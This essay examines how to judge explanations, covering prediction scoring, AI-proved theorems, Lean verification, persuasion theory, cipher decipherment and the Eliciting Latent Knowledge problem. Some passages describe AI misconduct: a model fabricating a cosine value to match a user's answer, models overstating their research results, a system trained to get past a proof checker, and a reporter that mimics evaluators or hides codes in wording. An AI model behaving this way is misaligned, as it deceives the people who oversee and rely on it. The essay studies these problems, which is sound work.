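Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober took a middle position in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). They imagine two scientists, Annie and Penny. Annie fits a curve to all the data, while Penny fits hers to part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. A curve that is flexible enough can pass through every point by following the random errors as well as the real pattern, but it will then predict new points badly. For people who can't inspect the curves, Penny's success is evidence that she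 avoided this mistake. Someone who can inspect both curves and see how many adjustable quantities each one needed may learn nothing more from knowing that Penny predicted some of the data.

People who read AI explanations usually can't see how the system produced them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from its user's answer and made up a cosine value to match, its written calculation looked like an ordinary one. A model can't work backward from a result that doesn't exist yet, so a prediction made in advance is useful even if Keynes is right that evidence supports a hypothesis equally well regardless of which came first.

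### A score with no credit for agreement

A tester can measure how much an explanation improves on what its reader already expected:

score = log₂(explanation's probability for what happened ÷ reader's probability for what happened)

The unit is the bit, and each bit means that the explanation gave the actual outcome twice the probability the reader did. Suppose the gardener thinks there is a 10% chance of rotten roots. If the explanation implies 60% and the roots are rotten, it scores log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.6 bits. If the roots are sound, the explanation had given that outcome 40% and the gardener 90%, so it scores log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.9), a loss of about 1.2 bits. The table adds two other explanations for the same gardener:

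| Probability of rot according to the explanation | Score if the roots are rotten | Score if they are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +2.6 | −1.2 |
| 95% | +3.2 | −4.2 |

An explanation that matches the reader's expectations always scores zero, even when both are right. The score measures what the explanation adds to those expectations, and a correct explanation may add very little for a knowledgeable gardener. A popular misconception also scores zero with a reader who shares it.

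A system can't score well simply by contradicting everyone. An explanation that implies a 60% chance of rot loses about 0.8 bits per plant on average if rot occurs in 10% of such cases, and gains about 1.1 if the true rate is 60%. Because the gardener's probability is fixed before the explanation arrives, a system gets the best average score by giving its actual estimate of the probability, however surprising or dull. A single plant proves little, since a bad explanation will sometimes get lucky.

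Few explanations include probabilities, so a tester can ask people for a forecast, show them the explanation, and then ask for a new forecast. Hong and Roth used a similar approach to measure how much explanations improved predictions of a model's answers. People have to write down their first forecast before anyone knows the outcome, because hindsight bias would otherwise make them remember having expected it.

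### Two theorems that many experts did not expect

In late 2026, AI systems proved two results in theoretical computer science that contradicted what many experts believed. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has at most three parts, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

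Faster methods existed, but their running time still grew exponentially. Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, asks whether a computer can solve 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(εn) steps for every ε above zero. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the claim that it can't. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation by one of its models, and Anthropic announced its own the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). The exponent per variable, 1/√log n, eventually drops below any fixed ε, but very slowly. Going from a thousand variables to a million reduces it by only about 30%, so the result matters much more for theory than for practice.

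Many researchers had built on ETH. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in Santa Barbara, estimated that the refutation could affect about 50 of his papers, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ramamohan Paturi, one of the two people who first proposed the hypothesis, recalls being surprised. Ryan Williams of MIT, however, had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years and felt vindicated.

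The score accounts for this difference between readers. Suppose a model had predicted with 99% confidence that ETH was false. Its score would be about 4.3 bits for a reader who had thought this 5% likely, but only about 1 bit for a sceptic who had thought it 50% likely.

The second theorem is about multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, with n rows and n columns. The school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and by applying it repeatedly to smaller blocks he lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.37. The answer contains n² numbers, so the exponent can't be below 2, and IFLScience reported that most experts expected it to be exactly 2.

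The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. In October, OpenAI published a method that reaches this exponent, and on 24 November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial'* reports that any circuit for multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions are not counted. For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the school method takes about 1.07 billion multiplications and Strassen's about 282 million. The answer has about 1 million entries, and the new bound requires at least about 3 million multiplications or divisions. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove the exponent is above 2.

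These systems also produced results that some researchers expected. Another of OpenAI's October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, had never doubted it, though many of her colleagues had.

Human mathematicians' expectations may have held them back by limiting what they tried. An AI system found a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture of Paul Erdős. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom observed that most people who had worked on the conjecture shared Erdős's belief that it was true, so they tried to prove it. The AI searched for evidence against it. Similarly, in the 2-4-6 task, people who tried only triples that fitted their guess rarely discovered that the guess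 was wrong. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to another famous claim, the Jacobian conjecture, and that several mathematicians confirmed it.

The surprise is evidence about the systems that found the proofs, because those systems could not have reached these conclusions by repeating what most experts believed. It has no bearing on whether the theorems are true, which depends on their proofs.

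### What a Lean check settles

OpenAI supplied versions of both proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. A Lean proof states the theorem and every step in exact code, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from the definitions and axioms. Style, confidence and length make no difference to the kernel, whereas the human and AI judges in earlier experiments accepted more wrong answers when a fluent argument came with them. The check also helps when experts disagree. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the matrix exponent is 2, which can't be true if it is 9/4. The kernel has accepted a proof of 9/4, so nobody has to decide which paper is more convincing.

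The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Chip.pl's *30-letnia hipoteza do kosza?* (2026) makes this point about the ETH proof. The theorem depends on a definition of one step of a computation. If a careless definition allowed unlimited work in a single step, it would be easy to write a "fast" algorithm for 3-SAT whose proof passed the check, but the result would not apply to real computers. A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, which is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

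The formal theorem may also be weaker than the one in the accompanying paper. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the Lean version of the ETH result proves a slightly slower running time than the paper does, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. For matrices, the Russian article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) notes that the Lean version covers circuits that don't use division, while the paper allows it. This difference is small because Strassen showed in 1973 that division saves no multiplications in problems of this kind over infinite number systems such as the real numbers, so the exponent there is the same either way.

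A formal proof can also rest on an assumption. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes how a company called Logical Intelligence translated a ChatGPT-generated paper about an Erdős counterexample into Lean. Lean checked that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of number theory, but it did not check the theorem itself, which takes more than 100 pages to prove. The theorem was well established, so the result was unlikely to be wrong, but a reader who heard only that "the proof passed Lean" would have overestimated what the computer had checked.

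Even the kernel can contain mistakes. In July 2026 its developers fixed a bug, described in Lean (2026), that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. A separately written checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug. The risk is greater with a system that was rewarded in training for getting past the checker by any means.

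Lean also doesn't check the prose meant to help people understand the proof. When the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture appeared, Moshkovitz complained to Aaronson, her husband, that the paper was nearly impossible to read without AI help and that its citations were often irrelevant and confusing. So a result can be true even when its explanation is of little use to readers.

Expert readers can still add a great deal. Within the month, Amir Shpilka published an exposition of the October matrix method that included an explicit algorithm (Shpilka, 2026, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*). Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found a result in the November paper that OpenAI had not announced. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, one step of the argument gives a new lower bound on the size of circuits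 that check whether a list contains a repeated item. The number of logic gates must grow faster than the length of the list, whereas earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems grew only in proportion to it. Williams called the question almost a black hole for research since the early 1970s. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result's importance.

### Counting the misses

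According to Aaronson, OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly 10% of them. A checked proof is valid no matter how many other attempts failed. Without a check on each answer, the same success rate would be a serious problem, because readers couldn't tell which answers were correct.

Laboratory experiments can provide such a check, because whether a protein binds its target doesn't depend on a model's predictions or its readers' expectations. In November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which reports tests of new proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so this result can't be attributed to GPT-6.2 alone.

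Whether 11% is impressive depends on what readers expected and what the system predicted. If a reader expected 1% of the designs to bind, a system that forecast 11% for each would gain about 0.24 bits per design on average, while one that produced the same designs but forecast 60% would lose about 0.51. The designs would be equally useful to a laboratory that could test them all, but the second system's confidence would mislead anyone who couldn't test them all.

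Binding also doesn't confirm the model's explanation of why a design works. If the explanation is that one part of the protein grips the target, a tester can predict that altering that part will stop the binding and that altering a part that supposedly doesn't matter won't. If either prediction fails, that counts against the explanation.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research organization Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for training AI that would be as good as a recent human method they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated these results. Epoch could measure the exaggeration because it knew how much the human method had gained.

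### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, a problem researchers call leakage. As in tests on published findings, a model may be repeating a known result instead of predicting it.

A forecasting test can leak its answers in ways that are hard to notice. A model that stopped training in June may still find the result of a September election if it can search the web. Even when the search is limited to pages from before the vote, someone may have updated one of them afterwards. The choice of questions can also give answers away. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects old questions that already have a definite answer, and one of them is "Will scientists find life on Mars before 2040?" That question could have a definite answer by 2026 only if scientists had found life, so a model could work out the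 answer without knowing anything about Mars.

The remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened, record the dated forecasts, and wait for the outcomes. This is slow and works best for questions that events will settle within weeks or months. It helps little with an explanation of a war that ended a century ago, unless the explanation implies something historians have yet to look for in the archives.

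ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, regularly gives language models new questions about the future and compares their forecasts with those of the general public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. Models had already overtaken the public. The institute extended the trend and estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, give or take about a year. The best models are now well ahead of GPT-4.5, so they may already match superforecasters.

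A forecaster can get a good Brier score without knowing anything its readers don't. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. A model that copies the price will forecast about as well as the market. If the price is 70% and the event happens, the model's Brier score for that question is 0.09, which is respectable. But for a reader who has seen the price, the model's relative score is log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.7), which is zero.

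## How many other explanations would have fitted just as well?

An AI system could explain a tomato plant's yellow leaves by too much water, too little water, a shortage of nitrogen or magnesium, a virus, or cold nights, and each explanation would fit. If the system shows the gardener only the explanation that sounds best, that explanation is appealing partly because there were so many to choose from.

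Suppose a system writes explanations for a false claim, and each one has a 5% chance of convincing a reader. The chance that at least one of n independent explanations succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If an explanation of a false claim convinces a reader 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of several independent explanations will convince them is 40% for 10 explanations and 92% for 50. If a single explanation of a true claim convinces 80% of the time, being convinced by one explanation has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 5, or 16, and should raise the reader's belief from 50% to 94%. But if the system picked the most convincing of 50 explanations, the ratio can't be higher than 1 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.08, and belief should rise to at most 52%.

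Fifty drafts of the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, so they offer fewer chances to find a convincing explanation by luck than 50 independent attempts would. If the attempts were independent, each could have only about a 0.1% chance of convincing readers by luck to keep the risk that at least one does so at 5%.

People rarely write 50 explanations, because it is hard work, but a language model can do it in minutes. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) notes that we lack a full theory of why persuasion takes so much human labour, and describes the worry that AI could reduce that labour to almost nothing. Approval training has also already done some of the work of selecting persuasive explanations, by favouring the kinds of answer that convinced raters.

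### A persuader who has seen the data

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) worked out how the freedom to choose among explanations affects a listener who judges them by how well they fit the facts. Their persuader can't hide or change any facts and can only propose a model, meaning an account of how likely the facts would be in each possible state of the world. The listener has a default model and switches to the persuader's if it makes the known facts more probable.

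In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed, and begins by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. In truth, one rate governs all the startups. The persuader proposes that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three count:

| Account | Probability of this record | Forecast for the next startup |
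|---|---|---|
| One success rate throughout (true) | 1.7% | 57% |
| A new success rate after the second failure (false) | 8.3% | 80% |

The investor adopts the false account because it fits five times better than the true one. It fits better because the persuader saw the record before deciding where to put the change. Even when the same rate applies to all five startups, at least one account with a false change will fit better than the true account more than half the time.

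The persuader does face a limit. An account that would change the listener's mind a great deal has to treat the facts as strong evidence for something the listener thought unlikely, which makes the facts themselves unlikely. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that, even if the listener will consider any account at all,

highest belief the persuader can produce = prior ÷ probability of the facts under the default account

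For example, an investor called Pat thinks 20% of actively managed funds are good. He believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones had high returns last year, so he puts the probability of high returns at 35%. When a fund has high returns, his belief that it is good rises to 43%, but he won't invest below 50%. A broker who claims that only good funds have high returns will fail, because that would make the probability of high returns at most 20%. A less extreme story can raise Pat's belief to 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or 57%, which is enough for him to invest. If he had started at 10%, no story could have raised his belief above 33%.

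The limit disappears when the facts are surprising enough. Under Pat's default account, very high returns had a probability of only 7%. If the fund had returns that high, the broker could convince him that it was certainly good. This is worrying, since people often ask an AI to explain something because it surprised them.

Judging explanations by fit also favours what the listener already believes. An account that makes the facts inevitable fits them perfectly but gives the listener no reason to change their mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition pushes persuaders toward such accounts, so it can leave beliefs where they started instead of moving them toward the truth. A chatbot's conversations are private by default, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that a persuader does better with private messages tailored to each listener than with one public message.

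In an experiment based on this theory, Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, found that a story's fit with the facts was key to its persuasiveness, and that advisers tailored their stories to the facts. But the theory assumes a rather naive listener, who ignores the persuader's freedom to choose the story. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) also considers a sophisticated listener, who accepts a causal story only if the data rule out every other possibility. It cites a 2025 study by Ambuehl and Thysen in which people were remarkably good at rejecting accounts that the data contradicted. That skill won't protect them from a persuader who has seen the data and offers only accounts that fit.

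### Counting the alternatives in a cipher

Nobody can count the alternatives to most explanations. Ciphers are an exception, because a proposed solution explains a string of signs, and we can work out how many solutions the method allowed.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. This is about 2^88.4, so the key contains about 88.4 bits of information.

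If every letter were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Letters in English are much more predictable than that, because "q" is nearly always followed by "u" and most strings of letters aren't words. English carries only about 1.5 bits per letter. *Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective* (2024) gives the difference, called redundancy, as about 3.2 bits per letter. So only about one in 2^(3.2n) strings of n letters reads as English. The number of wrong keys that we should expect to produce readable English by accident is therefore roughly

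2^88.4 ÷ 2^(3.2n)

The expected number of accidental solutions falls to 1 when n = 88.4 ÷ 3.2, which Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, works out as 27.6 letters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called this length the unicity distance. With 40 letters, the expected number is about one in 800 billion. The theory agrees fairly well with practice. People can usually find several solutions to a cryptogram of 20 letters, but almost never more than one to a cryptogram of 30.

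These figures assume that the solver sticks to one key. If the solver may also choose between two readings of each sign as they go along, every letter brings another bit of freedom, which cancels one of the 3.2 bits of redundancy:

| Readings allowed for each sign | Letters needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 4 | 74 |
| 8 | 442 |
| 10 | No length is enough |

When each sign can be read in ten ways, the number of possible readings grows faster than the text can rule them out, so a longer text makes the solution look more impressive without making it more likely to be right. An explanation that needs a new assumption for every new fact has the same problem.

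Two ciphers from the Zodiac Killer, who murdered people in California in the late 1960s, show how much length matters. One has 340 symbols, and three codebreakers solved it in 2020. Von zur Gathen (2021), in *Unicity distance of the Zodiac-340 cipher*, calculated that this cipher's unicity distance is at most 152 symbols, which supports their solution. The other cipher has 13 symbols and follows the words "My name is".

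According to The Yeshiva World's *Amateur Codebreaker Claims to Have Identified Killer*, a man who says he has solved the shorter cipher had an AI program list every possible 13-letter name. It produced about 71 million, which he compared with witness descriptions and other records until he settled on one. He told Fox News that a murdered woman's first name was the key to rearranging the symbols. The cipher already contained too little information to single out one name, and being free to choose a key and a rearrangement lets even more names fit.

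Opinions differ on how easy it is to find a name that fits. Cipher Mysteries' *zodiac killers z13 cipher meets z340 cipher* (2017) gives "Laura Catapult" and "Gary Lyle Large" as examples but considers such names relatively rare. A comment on Slashdot's *French Engineer Claims He's Solved the Zodiac Killer's Final Code* quotes a forum moderator who knew of one person who had about 100 names that fit perfectly. Even a few dozen would be too many to identify a murderer, so an identification would have to depend almost entirely on other evidence.

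### The ciphers that AI solved in 2026

In autumn 2026, people using AI solved dozens of historical ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, an AFP report from October, quotes Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. He said AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. The rest may remain unsolved for years because there is less material to help solve them.

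The best-known solution is of a letter from 1809. Napoleon had ordered his stepson Eugène to tell General Marmont, who was cut off on the Adriatic coast, where the French and allied armies were. The engineer Carter Church gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of the letter. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that the text is about 1,300 signs long and uses 155 different signs, with several for each common letter of the alphabet. The model found a partial key that a historian had catalogued without connecting it to this letter. The key gave the meanings of 33 signs, and the model worked out most of the rest.

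If each of the 155 signs could stand for any of 26 letters, the key would contain about 729 bits, and the unicity distance would be about 230 signs. According to Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026), some signs stood for whole French words. Allowing 1,000 possible meanings for every sign raises the distance to roughly 480 signs. Both distances are rough estimates that use the redundancy of English for a French text, but the letter is far longer than either.

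A solver can give a sign whatever meaning suits the sentence where it first appears, but the same meaning has to work every time the sign appears again. This letter has more than 1,100 such repeats, and each one is a check on the key. Church says there is essentially no chance that a wrong key would produce coherent and historically consistent text. The number of repeats supports his claim for the letter as a whole, but not equally for every sign. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* reports that five signs remain ambiguous because each appears only once.

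Other checks on the solution don't depend on this calculation. Napoleon's surviving letter to Eugène sets out what the message should contain, and the deciphered text repeats much of it. Tomokiyo reviewed the solution, and Church published his transcription, tables and computer scripts so that others can repeat the work. The match with Napoleon's letter means the text contained little that historians didn't expect. But the model couldn't have forced the expected words onto the cipher, because the same signs would have produced nonsense where they appear elsewhere.

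The decipherment can be right about what the signs mean even if what Eugène wrote to Marmont was false. The historian Zack White told Live Science that Napoleon had 60,000 fewer troops available than the letter claims.

*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes a shorter text with an even simpler key. In 1653 the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart printed two lines of 32 numbers after a set of 32 paragraphs. For each line, the model used the first number to pick a word from the first paragraph, the second number to pick one from the second, and so on, then took the first letter of each word. The resulting letters spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II, whom Urquhart supported. The 64 letters contain about 200 bits of redundancy. Even if the model had tried a billion rules, it would have used up only 30 of those bits.

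A similar rule, which uses the pages of another of Urquhart's books, deciphers most of a longer text of 285 numbers, but the solution needed adjustments. Of the 275 readable letters, 231 come from the expected word and the other 44 come from a word up to three places away. The page count also shifts by one partway through, and nine letters make no sense.

To account for these adjustments, we can subtract the information needed to describe them from the redundancy in the solution. It takes about 174 bits to specify which 44 letters are out of place and another 114 to specify by how much and in which direction. The readable letters contain about 880 bits of redundancy, so nearly 600 remain after the subtraction. The nine bad letters are also mildly reassuring, because a method flexible enough to produce any text would have produced sensible letters there too.

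### Wiggle room

In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg reported that the Hebrew text of Genesis contained hidden information about people who lived thousands of years after it was written. They looked for words spelled out by equally spaced letters, such as every fiftieth one. The names of 32 famous rabbis seemed to appear unusually close to their dates of birth or death, and the researchers estimated that a result this strong had a 1 in 60,000 probability of occurring by chance.

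McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999), in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, traced the result to the choices made in setting up the experiment. The rabbis were known by many names, nicknames and acronyms, with various spellings, and the original list used far fewer than half of them. McKay and colleagues made a list of comparable quality by keeping 83 of the original names, deleting 20 and adding 29. The new list produced a one-in-a-million result in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* and nothing of interest in Genesis.

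A few choices can produce such a result. Sixteen yes-or-no choices create 65,536 versions of an experiment. If the versions were independent, at least one would have about a two in three chance of reaching 1 in 60,000 by luck. Real versions overlap, so they aren't independent, but this experiment offered many more than sixteen choices. The result also depended heavily on a few names. Removing four of the 32 rabbis weakened it from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

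Witztum replied that rules had determined the original list and that the *War and Peace* list broke them. According to McKay and colleagues, most of these rules first appeared in writing nine or ten years after the original list, which didn't follow them consistently. They also made many small changes to the original experiment, such as writing the dates in other normal ways, and the great majority weakened the result. Even if the text contained a code, arbitrary choices would have no reason to favour the result so consistently. McKay and colleagues don't claim to know how this happened, and their statistical argument doesn't depend on whether anyone intended it.

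The Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in an unknown script, contains about 38,000 words, which is plenty of text to check a solution against. Yet as of October 2026 nobody has deciphered it, and the medievalist Lisa Fagin Davis says in Live Science's *Undeciphered Voynich manuscript may have been bound out of order, study finds* that researchers don't even know whether it is a code.

People have announced solutions anyway. Sözcü's *Dünyanın en gizemli kitabının sırrı çözüldü* reports that an AI read the opening pages as medical advice in a lost "proto-Romance" dialect, after filling gaps in the grammar by simulating how the language had evolved. The article names no researcher and gives no key. Gerard Cheshire announced a proto-Romance reading in 2019, and Davis dismissed it as circular. A translation from an unrecorded language can't be checked against a dictionary, so the translator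 can choose meanings that suit the pictures. If those choices add more than about 3.2 bits per letter, even 38,000 words can't confirm the result.

Reproducing the manuscript's statistics isn't enough either. *Voynich, le manuscrit que personne n’a jamais déchiffré* (Bouhadjera, 2026) describes a cipher that the journalist Michael Greshko designed using dice and playing cards. It turns Latin into text that statistically resembles the manuscript, but Greshko says the manuscript's author certainly didn't use it. A better test would be for a would-be decipherer to publish a fixed key and have someone else apply it to pages the decipherer had not yet read.

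### Short descriptions

Charging Urquhart's solution for its exceptions is an example of a general method called minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It prefers the explanation with the smallest total of

bits to state the explanation + bits to state the facts, given the explanation

A vague explanation is short, but stating the facts with its help still takes many bits. Adding a special clause for every fact reduces that number but makes the explanation longer. For the entrepreneur's record, stating the facts takes log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits, under the true account and log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits, under the false one, a difference of 2.3 bits. But the persuader could have put the change in any of four places, and stating which one takes 2 bits, so the false account's advantage shrinks to 0.3 bits. If the investor thinks such changes are rare, stating that one happened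 takes enough additional bits to make the true account shorter overall.

One objection is that an explanation's length depends on the language it is written in. "A witch did it" is very short in English, but a computer program specifying what a witch is and does would be very long. A theorem guarantees that an explanation's shortest lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that number can easily be larger than the difference in length between two explanations of a yellow leaf. The method also needs probabilities, which few explanations include.

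A true explanation can also be long. A plant may have died because of a leaking barrel, a week of rain and a neighbour who watered it twice. A consistent false system can be as short as the true one, which is why Krestnikov's small models showed no preference for correct mathematics over one consistent false rule.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch proposes a test that needs no calculation. A good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to explain. In one Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The myth would explain winter just as well with a different goddess or a different reason for Persephone's absence. In the modern explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere receives sunlight less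 directly for part of the year. Nobody can replace the tilt with something else and keep the rest of the explanation, and the same geometry requires the southern hemisphere to have summer during the northern winter.

Deutsch's idea that good explanations are hard to vary is close to the reasoning about ciphers. The 1809 solution is hard to vary because changing the meaning of a common sign would garble words throughout the letter, whereas a Voynich translator can change one word without affecting the next. Deutsch would object to expressing this idea in bits and probabilities. Like Popper, he holds that explanations survive criticism but never become probable, so he treats being hard to vary as a reason to prefer an explanation, not as a measure of how likely it is to be true.

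Deutsch's criterion has weaknesses. He gives no way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary, and critics can disagree about which changes count. Newton's theory of gravity was very hard to vary and turned out to be false, although Deutsch can reply that people were right to accept it until a better theory replaced it. The leaking barrel explanation is easy to vary, since a dripping hose would have drowned the plant equally well, but it may still be what happened.

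Whether an explanation seems replaceable also depends on what the person judging it knows. A gardener who knows of no other cause of yellow leaves will see no alternative to overwatering. An AI system that can make an equally good case for magnesium deficiency from the same description of the plant would correct that impression, but only if the gardener thinks to ask for another explanation.

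## What can be done when the reader has no way to check?

A gardener can test two explanations for the yellow leaves by digging up the plant and looking at the roots, but some readers can't check what they are told. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether a program has a security flaw, and any flaw would be too subtle for the company's engineers to recognize. If the system answers that the program is safe, the engineers can't tell whether it has reported what it found or what they would have concluded themselves.

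The system may have the right answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report the information it has about things its questioners can't observe.

### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks actions that lead to a video people would approve of. Some of its plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it on a screen in front of the camera.

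To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the screen somewhere in its computation. The developers therefore train another part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions about the room from the predictor's computation. They can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator finds where the predictor has placed the diamond and puts that into words. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they would answer as follows:

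| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

The developers can label only the first two cases, where the answers are the same. If they mislabel a case, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake.

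More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors. But they don't want to depend on these, because the AI is searching for plans that look good on the sensors, and a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all.

One approach is to look for a training method that works even in the worst case. One person proposes a method, and another describes a possible situation in which it would fail. The situation only has to be possible, so a counterexample is a reason to worry about the method rather than a prediction that it will fail.

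### Rewarding answers that depend on the hidden facts

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit behind this work, invited the public to propose solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, mostly for ideas that survived all the counterexamples it had listed by then.

One family of proposals uses the case in the last row of the table, where the camera shows the same picture whether the diamond is safe or stolen. The human simulator therefore gives the same answer in both situations, while the direct translator gives different ones. Developers could reward a reporter when its answers change with the predictor's internal state even though the video stays the same.

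The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose people who see the diamond on the video think there is a 5% chance that it is gone. The reporter could take a few arbitrary digits from the state and answer "no" whenever they fall in the lowest 5% of possible values. Its answers would vary with the state and earn the reward. But it would answer "no" 5% of the time whether or not the diamond was there, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.

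The fact-change test has the same weakness if the tester only checks whether an answer changes. The answer also has to change in the right direction, and the developers can't check that when they don't know where the diamond is.

A more elaborate version rewards the reporter when its answers help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would help less. However, the reporter could send information to the other AI through its choice of words. "The diamond is there" and "It's there, the diamond" mean the same to a person but could stand for different numbers in a code. Removing variation in wording doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reporter could also encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

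These counterexamples matter most if simulating a person is much easier for the network than translating its own knowledge. If translation is easier, ordinary training might produce the honest reporter without any special reward. The center also makes the pessimistic assumption that a network can use the more elaborate codes efficiently, which might not be true.

### A theorem about code reviewers

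Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this worry mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report makes an honest call that isn't truthful. They use the term "evaluation simulator" instead of "human simulator" because the evaluator could also be a machine.

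In their main example, developers train a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer supplies the labels. Suppose there are 10,000 pieces of code, and the model earns a point each time it matches the engineer. If both models are otherwise perfect, they score:

| The engineer's labels | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 10,000 | 10,000 |
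| Wrong for 50 pieces, all with a kind of flaw the engineer always misses | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| Wrong for 50 pieces because of unpredictable slips | 9,950 | 9,950 |

The theorems concern robustly capable models, which earn the highest possible expected reward in every situation, including new ones. When the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, as in the second row, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator. An honest model isn't robustly capable, because it gives up 50 points.

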